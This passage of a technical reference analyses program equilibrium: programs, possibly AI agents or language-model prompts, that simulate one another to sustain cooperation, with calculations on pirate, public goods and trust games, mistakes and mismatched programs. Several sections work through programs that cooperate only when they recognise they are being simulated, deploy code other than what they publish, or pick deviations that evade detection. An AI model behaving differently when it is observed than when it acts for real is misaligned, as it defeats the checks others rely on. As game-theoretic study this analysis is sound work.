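| What happens | Probability | Pirate 1 gets |
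|---|---|---|
| Both of the others hire lawyers | 36/64 | 9 |
| At most one hires a lawyer, and pirate 1 defects | 21/64 | 14 |
| At most one hires a lawyer, and pirate 1 cooperates | 7/64 | 10 |

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages 10 21/32, or about 10.66:

| What happens | Probability | Pirate 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 defects | 48/64 | 14 |
| Pirate 1 cooperates, and at least one of the others defects | 15/64 | 0 |
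| All three cooperate | 1/64 | 10 |

Hiring lawyers fails as a punishment because both pirates need to hire them in the same game, which happens only 9 times in 16. Defecting in response hurts pirate 1 only in games where pirate 1 happens to be cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments does no better than using the more effective one alone. Pirate 1 still gets more than the 10 from cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

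The deviation works only because pirate 1 is consistent within each history. (The calculations in the rest of this part are the reference's own.) Suppose pirate 1 instead chose anew in every round, still defecting three times in four. At ε = 0.1, each of the others would then see at least one defection in 87 percent of games, and pirate 1 would average 9.97 if they responded with lawyers. The consistent program averages about 11.2 at the same ε, because each of the others sees a defection in only 67.5 percent of games.

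Whether a punishment deters a pirate also depends on how often the pirate defects. When ε is close to zero, lawyers deter a pirate who defects in more than about 88 percent of games, and defecting in response deters one who defects in less than about 69 percent. Between these two values, neither punishment works. The other pirates also can't choose the punishment based on the frequency, because a single history shows either constant defection or none.

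With shared numbers, pirate 1's program would gain nothing. The other two would see a defection in exactly the games where pirate 1 defects, except when T is 0, and pirate 1 would average about 9.6 at ε = 0.1. Text-comparing programs don't need shared numbers for this, because the other two always detect that pirate 1's text is different and can hire lawyers every time.

### The general condition

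The same kind of deviation is possible in any game. Suppose the players have agreed on strategies s_1, …, s_n, which give player i an average payoff of v_i. Player i can switch to another strategy s′ with probability q, making the same choice throughout each history. Each of the others then notices with probability at most q, independently of the rest and of player i's real move. Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated πBots can sustain the agreement only if the other players have punishments P_j such that, for every s′ and every q between 0 and 1,

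v_i ≥ u_i( (1−q)s_i + q·s′ , (1−q)s_j + q·P_j for every other player j ).

The right-hand side is player i's average payoff when player i deviates with probability q and each of the others punishes with probability q, all independently. The punishment P_j can depend on the action player j saw but not on q, so the same punishments have to work against both rare and frequent deviations.

A slightly stronger condition guarantees an equilibrium. If the deviation always leaves player i worse off by at least λq, for some fixed λ > 0, then πBots with a small enough ε sustain the agreement. (The published statement has a minus sign in front of λq, but the proof works only with a plus.) The bots' policies follow a fixed schedule that contains each action in the right proportion, so any departure from it is visible. As ε shrinks, the probability that another player notices a deviation approaches q.

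Together these two conditions settle almost every case, leaving open only borderline ones, such as an agreement where a player breaks even by deviating.

There is also a simpler test, which considers only very rare deviations. When q is tiny, two of these independent events almost never happen in the same game. Let g be what player i gains by deviating while everyone else follows the agreement, and let ℓ_j be the most that player j alone could cost player i while everyone else, including player i, follows it. If

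g > the sum of all the ℓ_j,

then uncorrelated πBots can't sustain the agreement.

An agreement can pass this test and still fail. In the pirate game, g is 4, and either of the others can make pirate 1 lose all 10 pieces by defecting alone, so the sum is 20 and the agreement passes. The others can therefore deter very rare defection by defecting in response. But only the full inequality shows that this punishment fails against a pirate who defects three-quarters of the time.

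### When payoffs add up

The problem disappears if the payoffs are additively separable, that is, sums of separate effects from each player's action. Each punishment then lowers the deviator's payoff by the same amount, whether or not another punishment falls in the same game. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games uncorrelated πBots can sustain any payoffs that independent choices can achieve and that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

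The general inequality shows why this works. If the payoffs are sums, the right-hand side becomes

(1−q) × the agreed payoff + q × the payoff from always deviating and always being punished.

If the punishment is enough to deter a permanent deviator, it is therefore enough to deter an occasional one. Players also lose nothing by giving up lotteries in these games, because average payoffs depend only on how often each player takes each action. (This last point is the reference's own.)

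The linear public goods game qualifies, because each contribution adds m to every player's payoff regardless of who else contributes. The bounds on ε are the same as in the version with shared random numbers, so ten players with m = 0.2 can still use any ε up to 0.556.

Sharing random numbers changes how the responses are distributed across games. With ten players and ε = 0.05, a permanent defector faces 8.55 responses on average, with or without shared numbers. With shared numbers, all nine other players respond in 95 percent of games and none respond in the rest. With private lists, all nine respond in only 63 percent of games, but it is extremely unlikely that none do. These figures are the reference's own.

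Private lists are also enough for the game in which player 1 must punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defected first, because player 1 can tell from its own simulated history who started. If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the other two responds with probability at least (1−ε)q, so no player gains by defecting when ε is below 1/6. This is the same bound as with shared numbers, although the two responses now often occur in different games.

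Many public goods don't have separable payoffs, because the effect of one player's contribution depends on what the others do. In an example made up for this reference, three players each hold one unit, and a bridge worth 3 to every player gets built only if at least two of them contribute. Everyone gets 3 if all three contribute, and a player who keeps the unit while the other two contribute gets 4.

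If one player always keeps the unit, the others stop contributing and the player ends up with about 1. But a player who keeps it only 5 percent of the time gains, averaging about 3.03 instead of 3. Each of the other two also keeps a unit in about 5 percent of games, but they both still contribute in most of the games where the first player doesn't, and the bridge gets built even with one contribution missing.

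The simple test detects this case, because g is 1 and neither of the other players can lower the deviator's payoff by acting alone. With shared numbers, full contribution would be an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. The players could do even better by taking turns skipping their contributions, which would give each 3⅓ on average. Without shared numbers, two of them can still build the bridge while the third always skips, since either contributor would lose the bridge by stopping. This arrangement needs no simulation, but it is less fair.

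### Would more simulations help?

The longer history gives uncorrelated πBots an advantage over Oesterheld's original version even with two players. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be charitable and return $4, or greedy and return $2.

Suppose player 1 always sends the money, and player 2 is charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Each averages about $3. Player 1's program looks at the previous round and keeps the money if player 2 was greedy when it should have been charitable. If player 2 is always greedy, player 1 keeps the money about half the time, and player 2 averages about $2. The original πBot can't enforce this arrangement. It sees one action but not the round it belongs to, so it can't distinguish permitted greed from cheating.

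A small change to the payoffs defeats the uncorrelated πBots too. Suppose a greedy player 2 now keeps all $6:

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sends | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| Player 1 keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

The players would like player 1 to send the money and player 2 to be fair. Player 2 gains $4 by being greedy, but player 1 can take away only $2 by keeping the money when player 2 is fair. The simple test therefore rules out this agreement. For example, if player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time and player 1 keeps the money a quarter of the time, independently, player 2 averages $2.25 instead of $2. (This figure and the formula below are the reference's own.)

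Player 1 can solve the problem by simulating player 2 twice, with different random numbers, and sending the money only if both simulations return Fair. To get two independent samples, the program can split its random list into its odd and even entries. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 1 now sends the money with probability (1−q)², and player 2's average payoff is

(1−q)²(2+4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

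which is below 2 for every q above zero. The second sample roughly doubles the response to rare greed, and this is just enough to deter it.

Player 1 prefers sending the money to a fair player 2, so player 2 doesn't need to simulate and can submit a program that always returns Fair. Player 1's two simulations then end immediately, whereas simulating twice would normally start a growing tree of simulations.

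Cooper and colleagues draw two ideas from this example. The first is that programs can sample one another several times, as long as each sample comes from an earlier time step than the program taking it. The second is that the players can have different distributions of time steps. Here player 2 is always at the first step, and player 1 is always at a later step and samples player 2 at the first.

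### What counts as a simulating program?

To find out how far such improvements can go, Cooper and colleagues consider every *simulationist program*, meaning a program that uses the other programs only by running them. It can run them any number of times, on any random numbers. It can also run them against programs the players did not submit, if those are also simulationist.

Without this last restriction, a program could learn about another program's text without reading it. For example, player 1 could write a helper program that reads its opponent's text and cooperates only if the text contains a particular line. If player 1 then runs player 2's FairBot against the helper, the FairBot usually simulates the helper and copies its action, so player 1 would learn whether player 2's text contains the line.

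The programs must also satisfy a condition on halting. If they halt against one another, they must still halt when one player switches to any program that halts on every input where the old one did. This excludes programs that run forever when they detect a deviation. Payoffs are undefined when programs don't halt, so such a program would leave the deviator's payoff undefined rather than lower it. Both kinds of πBot from the 2025 paper satisfy the condition.

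### Why the pirates still can't cooperate

Every simulationist program has a depth, which works like a time step even if the program never draws one. The depth is the length of the longest chain of nested simulations that the program starts on a given random list. A program that simulates nobody has depth 0, a program that simulates only programs of depth 0 has depth 1, and so on.

A deviator can use this depth to avoid detection. Its program first runs the agreed program to measure the depth on the list it received. If the depth is below some threshold t₀, it acts as agreed, and otherwise it deviates. Only programs that reach a depth of at least t₀ + 1 can detect the deviation and respond, because the simulations that shallower programs run all have a depth below t₀, where the deviator acts as agreed.

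Cooper and colleagues use this deviation to prove a limit on which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain. They compare the program game with an easier one, where each player draws a time step independently and sees everyone else's exact action probabilities at every earlier step. If no policies in the easier game can deter threshold deviations from an outcome, no simulationist programs can sustain it. More samples can't overcome this limit, because players in the easier game already know what unlimited sampling would reveal.

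In the pirate game, let t₀ be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 defects whenever its program reaches t₀. The other pirates have to use lawyers to deter this. Defecting wouldn't be enough, because pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three-quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5.

Suppose pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, which is the best case for deterrence. Write a for the probability that pirate 1 defects and b for the probability that pirate 2 notices. Pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 doesn't notice, and loses 1 whenever pirate 2 hires a lawyer. The deviation therefore doesn't pay if

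4a(1−b) − b ≤ 0, which means b ≥ 4a/(4a+1).

Since a is at least 3/4, b must be at least 3/4 too. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach a depth of t₀ + 1 with probability at least 3/4.

But pirate 2 could then defect whenever it reached t₀ + 1. By the same argument, pirate 1 would have to reach t₀ + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter this, which contradicts the choice of t₀ as the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with at least that probability. Each pirate would need to look deeper than the other, so the required depth would rise forever, but programs that halt have a finite depth.

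Suppose all three pirates use πBots with ε = 0.1. They look back on at least two rounds with probability 0.81 and at least three with probability 0.729. If pirate 1 defects whenever it looks back on two or more rounds, it averages about 11.0 against lawyers and about 11.5 if the others defect in response. The figures are the reference's own.

This proves that simulationist programs without shared random numbers can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In this game, however, the pirates give up at most one gold piece each. If all three hire lawyers from the start, each gets 9, and nobody can gain by changing their action, because the other two lawyers still enforce the split. (This observation is the reference's own.)

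### One government and 99 citizens

In all the πBots so far, the probability that a program looks back on a given number of rounds falls by a fixed factor with each additional round. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this pattern itself prevents cooperation. One player is a government that chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and the other 99 are citizens who each pay or evade taxes.

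| | Nobody evades | 1 to 98 citizens evade | All 99 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's payoff under democracy | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Government's payoff under dictatorship | 1 | 1 | −100 |

| | Citizen pays | Citizen evades |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen's payoff under democracy | 0 | 1 |
| Citizen's payoff under dictatorship | −0.1 | −10 |

The question is whether programs can sustain a democracy in which every citizen pays, even though the government would gain 1 by becoming a dictatorship and each citizen would gain 1 by evading. The government threatens to become a dictatorship if citizens evade, and the citizens threaten to stop paying if it does.

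Suppose a citizen evades taxes with a small probability p, and the government notices and responds with a small probability q. The two events are independent, so the citizen almost never evades under a dictatorship, and the penalty of 10 for doing so hardly matters. The citizen's main loss is the 0.1 from living under a dictatorship while paying taxes. Deterring rare evasion therefore requires q to be about ten times p. At great depths, the government has to be much more likely than any citizen to look back that far.

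With fixed grounding probabilities, this is possible only if the government's ε is smaller than every citizen's. But then the government is more likely than any citizen to reach any given depth, including shallow ones. Suppose the government becomes a dictatorship whenever it reaches the greatest depth that it reaches with probability at least 0.93. Only a revolt by all 99 citizens hurts a dictatorship, and since each citizen notices with probability below 0.93, they all notice in fewer than one game in a thousand. Some citizens may also evade while the government is democratic, which lowers its payoff by 10, but this can happen in at most 7 percent of games. The government still gains at least about 0.15 on average, so the citizens can't deter it.

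Cooper and colleagues then give the two sides different distributions:

| Rounds looked back on | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Never |
| One | 0.2% | 99% |
| Two or more | 19.8% | 1% |

If the government is always a dictatorship, every citizen looks back at least one round, sees the dictatorship, and evades, so the government gets −100. If the government is a dictatorship only when it looks back at least one round, that happens in 20 percent of games, and each citizen sees a dictatorship in only 1 percent. But with 99 citizens, at least one sees a dictatorship in 63 percent of games. That citizen usually evades while the government is democratic, which lowers the government's payoff by 10, so the government averages about −4.8.

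The government can also deter the citizens. One who always evades faces a dictatorship in 19.8 percent of games and averages about −1.2. One who evades only when looking back on two or more rounds does so in 1 percent of games, but the government notices in almost 20 percent, which costs more than the evasion gains. (The averages in this example are the reference's own, from the payoffs in the tables.)

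The limit on simulationist programs no longer rules out the democracy once players can look back by different amounts, but this doesn't prove that programs can sustain it.

### What remains open

Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain without shared random numbers. For two players, the known limit excludes very little. Cooper and colleagues prove that it never rules out an agreement that is strictly efficient and gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. Strictly efficient means, roughly, that at least one player would be worse off if the two shifted, even slightly, towards any other pair of strategies. The trust game with the greedy player who keeps all $6 is an example, and two samples are enough to solve it. It is not known whether suitable programs exist for every such agreement.

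Cooper and colleagues also sketch a more general program that might come closer to the limit. Every player has its own distribution of time steps. For each step below a cutoff, the program takes k independent samples of every other program's action, and for each later step it takes only one. The program uses the repeated samples to detect how often a player deviates at early steps. They hope that deviations confined to the later steps are rare enough for a simple punishment to deter them.

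The program also has to avoid punishing players for punishing someone else, so it repeats the simulations that a sampled program should have run and checks whether the sampled action follows from their results.

Their Conjecture 1 describes a game in which players have this kind of limited information. Each player draws a time step, sees a fixed number of samples of the others' behavior at each earlier step, and sees what the sampled players would have observed. As printed, the conjecture supposes that this game has an equilibrium with certain payoffs but gives no conclusion. The intended conclusion is presumably that simulationist programs can achieve the same payoffs. Even if this is true, it may not cover every outcome within the proven limit, because players in this game see only samples, while players in the game used to prove the limit see exact probabilities. Cooper and colleagues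 leave open how many such uncovered outcomes there are.

Neither the conjecture nor the full characterisation appears to have a published solution. Duclaux and colleagues cite the simulation results and regard a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what a program does. But they focus on programs that search for formal proofs, because naive mutual simulation can run forever.

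## How do errors build up as the group grows?

The results so far assume that every run of a program returns the action its author intended. In practice a run can fail, for instance because of a hardware fault or a timeout. Suppose each run of a cooperating program returns Keep by mistake with probability δ, independently of all other runs, and never contributes by mistake. Other programs can't tell a simulated mistake from a deliberate defection, so they respond to it and the damage spreads. (The formulas and figures for mistakes are the reference's own.)

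### Mistakes in a single chain

Take the schemes in which each program simulates one other, and let x be the probability that a program contributes. To contribute, it must avoid making a mistake itself, and it must either act blindly or see a contribution. So

x = (1−δ)[ε + (1−ε)x],

which gives

x = (1−δ)ε / (1 − (1−δ)(1−ε)).

At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the success rate is about 0.83. A 1 percent error rate produces a 17 percent failure rate because a chain averages 20 runs, including the real one, and every program after a mistake copies it.

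The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, but larger groups still do worse because they may need a smaller ε to deter defectors. Mistakes lower the limit on ε further. A program that mistakenly keeps its unit would do so whether or not another player defected, so a mistake weakens deterrence just as a blind contribution does. The earlier upper bounds on ε now apply to 1−(1−ε)(1−δ), which is roughly ε + δ. For ten players with random targets and m = 0.2, the largest workable ε falls only from 0.122 to 0.113. For 100 players who share a total return of 2, it falls from 0.0102 to 0.0002, and at that value the programs contribute only about 2 percent of the time.

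### Mistakes in a shared history

With shared time steps and memoization, a program's history contains nT distinct runs. Under permanent punishment, the program contributes only if none of them returns Keep, and they are all free of mistakes with probability (1−δ)^(nT). Averaging over T gives

ε / (1 − (1−ε)(1−δ)^n).

At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the group size now matters a great deal:

| Players | Simulated runs in the history, on average | Chance of no mistakes in the history |
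|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.12 |

Errors would build up even more without memoization. If ten programs repeated every simulation from scratch, each repeat could fail separately, and the 0.36 would drop to about 0.11. Storing results therefore reduces errors as well as saving time.

The players' histories may also differ. If a bug always occurs on the same input, the same mistake appears in every history and all the players stop contributing at the same time. If faults are random and each player keeps a separate store, a mistake may appear in one player's history but not in the others'. Each player contributes equally often in both cases, but all ten contribute together in 32 percent of games in the first case and only 7 percent in the second. This doesn't affect average payoffs in the public goods game, but it would matter a lot to the pirates, who need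 both lawyers in the same game.

### How small must δ be?

When ε and nδ are both small, the chance of a history without mistakes is roughly ε/(ε + nδ). As a rule of thumb, nδ must therefore be small compared with ε. If the two are equal, about half of all histories contain a mistake. With ten players and ε = 0.05, δ must be below about 0.0006, or one mistake in 1,700 runs, for 90 percent of histories to be free of mistakes.

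The players could instead raise ε, which shortens the history, but deterrence limits how far they can go. With permanent punishment, the condition for deterring a defector becomes

m(n−1)(1−ε)(1−δ)^n ≥ 1−m.

The factor (1−δ)^n is new. A player who contributes may still be punished because someone made a mistake, so it has less cooperation to lose by defecting.

Ten players with m = 0.2 can raise ε to 0.5 and still deter defection, and at that value 91 percent of their histories are clean. With m = 0.12, they can raise ε only to 0.099, where barely half of the histories are clean.

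In large groups, the condition can fail at every ε. When contributions have a total return of 2 and δ = 0.01, permanent punishment can't sustain contribution among more than 70 players, although without mistakes it works for any number.

### Shorter punishments

When punishment is permanent, one mistake causes a lasting breakdown in cooperation. An obvious remedy is shorter punishment, which Cooper and colleagues mention, though they don't study mistakes.

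Suppose everyone keeps their unit for one round after a mistake and then starts afresh. Let e = 1−(1−δ)^n be the chance that at least one of n runs goes wrong, and let C be the chance that the real round is not a punishment round. The real round is cooperative if it is the opening round, if the round before was cooperative and free of mistakes, or if the round before was itself a punishment. So

C = ε + (1−ε)[(1−e)C + (1−C)],

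which gives C = 1/(1+(1−ε)e). For ten players, this raises the chance from 0.36 to 0.92.

Unfortunately, one round is then slightly too short. At ε = 0.05, a defector still gains 0.8, but its expected loss drops from 0.95 to 0.79. The table shows C for longer punishments, again with a total return of 2:

| Length of punishment | 10 players, m = 0.2 | 50 players, m = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 0.36 | 0.12 |
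| Five rounds | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Two rounds | 0.85 | 0.58, but too weak to deter |
| One round | 0.92, but too weak to deter | 0.73, but too weak to deter |

The ten players could make a single round work by lowering ε to about 0.034, or keep permanent punishment and raise ε to about 0.509. They would contribute about 91 percent of the time either way. The rates match because a punishment has to lower a defector's payoff by at least the 0.8 it gained, and programs can't distinguish a defection from a mistake. If everyone takes part in the punishment, every mistake lowers everyone's payoff by at least that much.

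The group can do better if fewer players punish. Shared random numbers could select five of the other nine to keep their units for one round, while the other four keep contributing. At ε = 0.05, this lowers the offender's payoff by about 0.9, which is still enough to deter defection. The average contribution rate rises to between 94 and 95 percent.

### Forgiving some defections

Mistakes are a known problem for tit for tat because it retaliates for accidental defections just as it does for deliberate ones. Oesterheld's FairBot behaves like tit for tat, so it is natural to try the usual remedy, a "generous" version that sometimes cooperates after a defection.

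For programs that copy one other player, however, generosity is equivalent to a higher grounding probability ε. If a program ignores its simulation's result with probability f and contributes anyway, it contributes regardless of what the others do with total probability ε + (1−ε)f. Raising ε to that value has the same effect and requires fewer simulations.

Programs that see the whole group could instead ignore a single Keep in any round. Two of ten programs rarely make a mistake in the same round, so the chance of avoiding punishment rises from 0.36 to about 0.92. But one player could then keep its unit every round and get 2.8 instead of 2, so every player has an incentive to be that player. Excusing only each player's first Keep would limit the abuse, but players would still have an incentive to use that Keep on purpose.

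Repeated sampling, as in the general program that Cooper and colleagues sketch, works better because it can filter out accidents. If a program runs every simulation three times and records the majority action, a 1 percent error rate falls to 0.03 percent. The chance of a clean history is then 0.95 for ten players and 0.78 for 50. This takes three times as many simulations, and it fails if a bug makes the same mistake every time. Recording only the majority also hides rare defection. If mistakes hardly ever happened, one of the ten players could deliberately keep its unit in 0.7 percent of runs and gain about 0.003 per game.

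### Was the defection a punishment?

When a program keeps its unit, the cause may be a mistake, a defection or a justified response to another program. The consistency check in Cooper and colleagues' sketch is meant to identify justified responses. If A samples B and gets Keep, A reruns the simulations that B should have run, and treats B's choice as justified if the agreed policy also returns Keep.

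This check can fail when mistakes are random. If B kept its unit because one of its simulations failed, A's repeat of that simulation will succeed 99 percent of the time at δ = 0.01. B's response then looks unprovoked, and A blames B. The check is more reliable when the mistake comes from a bug that a particular input always triggers, because A's repeat fails in the same way and A does not blame B.

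Filtering out justified responses also has a drawback for programs that copy one other player. If they ignored every Keep that passed the check, mistakes would stop spreading, and at ε = 0.05 the programs would contribute about 98 percent of the time. But only direct responses to a real defector would remain, so cooperation would again require m above 1/2.

### What carries over from repeated games?

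Some results about noise in repeated games also apply to program games, because of the link Cooper and colleagues drew between the two. If all the players see the same mistakes, a player's average payoff with shared time steps is still ε times the total payoff in a repeated game where the players make those mistakes. If each player sees different mistakes, the link holds only for additively separable payoffs.

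*The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1988) contains the best-known pessimistic result about large groups. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, natural selection is unlikely to favor cooperation in a repeated n-person prisoner's dilemma if groups have more than about ten members, unless the members are very closely related. Reciprocators in such models typically follow a threshold rule, cooperating in the first round and continuing only if enough others also cooperated.

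The limit of ten members concerns whether reciprocators can spread through a population, so it doesn't apply to a program equilibrium, which only has to withstand one player switching programs. People who submit programs can also choose them deliberately, and genetic relatedness plays no part. But cooperation is still hard to get started if players meet at random and copy whatever has done well, as with the πBots in a mixed population.

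A later paper, *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, notes that the pessimistic view assumed all-or-nothing cooperation. In a talk with the same title, Takezawa reported that the results change significantly if players adjust their contributions in proportion to the average contribution of the others. Programs that copy a random other player behave similarly, since each contributes with a probability that depends on the share of the others who contribute. A mistake by one of ten players therefore makes each of the others only slightly less likely to contribute. This is why the chain's 0.83 doesn't fall with group size at a fixed ε, while the threshold rule's 0.36 does.

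I would not rely heavily on the evolutionary half of this comparison. *Super-Additive Cooperation* finds that repeated interaction doesn't reliably support the evolution of cooperation when actions vary continuously, because a strategy that earlier models usually excluded undermines it. Programs in the public goods game also choose between only two actions, and just the probabilities of those actions vary.

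Experiments with people agree with the calculations, but for partly different reasons. In a public goods experiment, *The cost of noise* (2021) found that strong noise in punishment cut the average payoff per round from 10.1 to 5.6 units. Participants punished more often, and many hedged by contributing about half of the maximum. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) cites a similar finding by Ambrus and Greiner that costly punishment does less to establish cooperation in three-person games when there is noise. A πBot wouldn't hedge unless its author had programmed it to, so these results are a poor guide to how much programs would lose.

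Noise also weakens one argument for why punishment can survive in large groups. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) observe that punishers lose little by punishing once defectors are rare, while cooperators still give up as much as before. But mistakes keep giving punishers something to punish, even if nobody defects on purpose. Among 50 programs at δ = 0.01, at least one makes a mistake in 39 percent of rounds.

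Group size can also matter when the incentives stay the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in repeated dilemmas but held constant how patient players had to be for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. People choosing which program to submit would face the same uncertainty, even if the programs never made mistakes.

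### Programs that don't match

Players who write their programs separately may choose different grounding probabilities ε. The simulations still end, but when time steps are shared and mistakes occur, the program with the smallest ε can greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose nine of ten players use ε = 0.05, the tenth uses ε = 0.01, and all punish permanently. The tenth program looks back on an average of 99 rounds, compared with 19 for the others, so it is much more likely to find a mistake. It then keeps its unit, and the others detect this and keep theirs too. At δ = 0.01, the chance that any given one of the nine intends to contribute drops from 36 to 13 percent.

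The same mismatch has little effect when each program copies one other program chosen at random. The tenth program's chains run a little longer, and the other nine contribute 82.1 percent of the time instead of 83.2 percent.

Short punishments can also go wrong if the programs' histories start in different rounds. Suppose A makes a mistake in one round, and everyone is due to keep their units in the next as punishment. B has a larger ε than the others, and its history starts in that punishment round. Because B's history doesn't include A's mistake, B treats the punishment as an unprovoked defection and keeps its unit one round later, when the others have gone back to contributing. The others then treat B's move as an unprovoked defection and punish it. The two sides can continue punishing each other in this way.

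Mixing punishment policies causes similar trouble. If nine programs punish for two rounds and the tenth punishes forever, the first mistake makes the tenth keep its unit in every later round. The nine contribute again after two rounds, detect that the tenth kept its unit, and punish for two more. They therefore contribute only in every third round, so one unforgiving program removes most of the benefit of the others' leniency.

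The extreme case is a member that always keeps, perhaps because its program is broken. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the other nine contribute in only 5 percent of games under permanent punishment, 35 percent with two-round punishments, and 30 percent with random targets. If m = 0.2, they would do better to ignore the broken program, since each gets 1.8 if all nine contribute and only 1 if they all stop. They can do this safely if everyone agrees beforehand that this one player is excused. If any player could earn the excuse by always keeping, they would all have a reason to submit a program that does so.

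## What do the results require of real programs, and what has been tried?

Mistakes are only one way real programs differ from those in the theorems. The theorems also assume that the code a player submits is the code that acts, that every program can run every other, that whoever runs a program chooses its random numbers, and that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated.

Some methods don't need all four. If each program copies one other program, arranged in a ring or chosen at random, every simulation can draw fresh random numbers from any source. Programs with time steps need to control the random numbers, because they put a simulated program in an earlier round by deleting entries from its list of them.

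### Publishing code and running it

A player could publish a program that cooperates conditionally but deploy one that always keeps its unit. The others would simulate the published program, see it contribute, and contribute too. With ten players and m = 0.2, the cheat would get 2.8 instead of 2, and no grounding probability makes cheating unprofitable.

Smart contracts, which Cooper and colleagues name as a possible application, come closest to meeting this condition. They are programs on a blockchain, where the public code is the code that runs, unless a contract lets its owner replace it later. For AI agents, Oesterheld gave the example on the AXRP podcast of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system managing its donations. Other charities could condition their own donations on that code, but they would need some assurance that the charity uses it.

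Many owners would rather not publish anything. Oesterheld noted that trading firms already have programs on both sides of a deal, but their interests are so opposed that revealing the code would only help a competitor. In auctions, usually only the auctioneer announces an algorithm. He also compared source code to constitutions and to policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. People can partly read these, but they can't run a government on a list of random numbers as they can a program.

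Running a program is easier than proving things about it. Cooper and colleagues note that proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, whereas a simulation only needs the network's output. Duclaux and colleagues mention that a company might let outsiders query a model without exposing its weights. Such queries could replace simulations if the company accepted every input the program would receive in the real game. But the company would see each query, so it could answer queries with one program and play the game with another.

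If nobody can run B's program at all, B can keep its unit in every game, because no simulation will ever reveal it.

### What if a program sometimes recognises a simulation?

A program that always recognises simulations can contribute in them and defect in the real game. Partial recognition harms some methods much more than others. In this reference's own calculation, program B recognises each simulation independently with probability d. B contributes when it recognises a simulation and keeps its unit otherwise, including in the real game. There are ten players, with m = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, so deterring B takes four responses on average.

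With random targets, each chain that reaches B gets only one look at it. The expected number of responses falls from 6.1 to 6.1(1−d), and B profits once d is above about 0.35. With shared time steps and permanent punishment, B has to avoid detection in every round of the history. The expected number of responses is

9[1 − ε/(1−(1−ε)d)],

which stays above four until d reaches about 0.96. A long history therefore gives considerable protection against a program that recognises simulations unreliably, but none against one that always does.

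### Prompts as programs

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and a random number determines which one comes next. With a fixed seed, those random numbers are the same each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

The shared-time-step method needs more than a seed, because changing the seed gives another sample of the model's answer but doesn't put the model in an earlier round. An ordinary program would have to read the shared sequence, work out T, run the earlier rounds and give the model their history. The model would then serve as the policy π, with a seed taken from the same sequence. This arrangement also preserves the halting result, because a model that had to delete the numbers itself might sometimes fail to, and the simulations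 would then go deeper than they should.

Even with a fixed seed, a model may answer the same request differently. Rounding can vary with the hardware or the other requests a server is handling, and one changed word can alter everything after it. The provider may also update the model between the simulation and the real move.

Players who keep separate stores can then end up with different histories. If a repeated run gives a different action one time in a thousand, two such players will have identical histories only about 83 percent of the time at T = 19, when ten players need 190 distinct runs. The apply\* function doesn't help, because it detects reading from the private list, not changes in rounding. A common store would give everyone the same history, but each real move would still come from a new run.

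Outputs that can't be reproduced therefore make a group with shared random numbers behave more like one without them. In the public goods game, this does limited harm if the differences are rare. In the pirate game, where two players have to hire lawyers at the same time, it could remove the deterrent. A chain in which each program copies one other doesn't need repeated runs to give identical outputs, so it is probably the safer design for language models, but it can't be used to identify who defected first.

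### Simulation that reveals only the odds

Kovařík and colleagues showed that Alice can gain nothing by paying to simulate Bob's robot if the simulation reveals only the probabilities of its moves. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, knowing those probabilities doesn't help her. Predicting its exact move would let her win every time.

In their trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each of them earns $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes the whole loan. If Alice had already simulated the robot and found that it cooperates slightly more than five times in six, she would lend. But her average gain from lending would be less than the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she walks away.

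Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation of this kind can't help in any game where the robot observes Alice's choice before acting. It can help if she has a fallback the robot can't recognise. Suppose she can secretly protect part of her money, so that each player earns only $10,000 from cooperation but defection costs her only $25,000. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice prefers this partial trust to full trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore won't lower the rate below 88 percent, where full trust earns her almost $6,000 on average.

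In one equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot and occasionally submits one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes offers partial trust without simulating. By the reference's own calculation, she averages about $3,400 and he averages about $17,200. If the robot could recognise partial trust, Bob could make it defect whenever Alice chose that option, which would make her fallback worthless.

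They also find benefits in some games that combine trust with coordination, and in games where the simulated player needs privacy. In the privacy games, learning only the odds of each action can be better than learning the exact action, because a player who picks a password at random can be simulated without revealing it. In general, deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every game.

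A program that fixes its reply in advance can do better by sampling repeatedly, as in the trust game that two simulations solved. (This extension is the reference's own, and it ignores the cost of simulating.) Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's robot four times with fresh randomness and lends only if all four runs cooperate. If the robot cooperates with probability c, Bob earns, in thousands of dollars,

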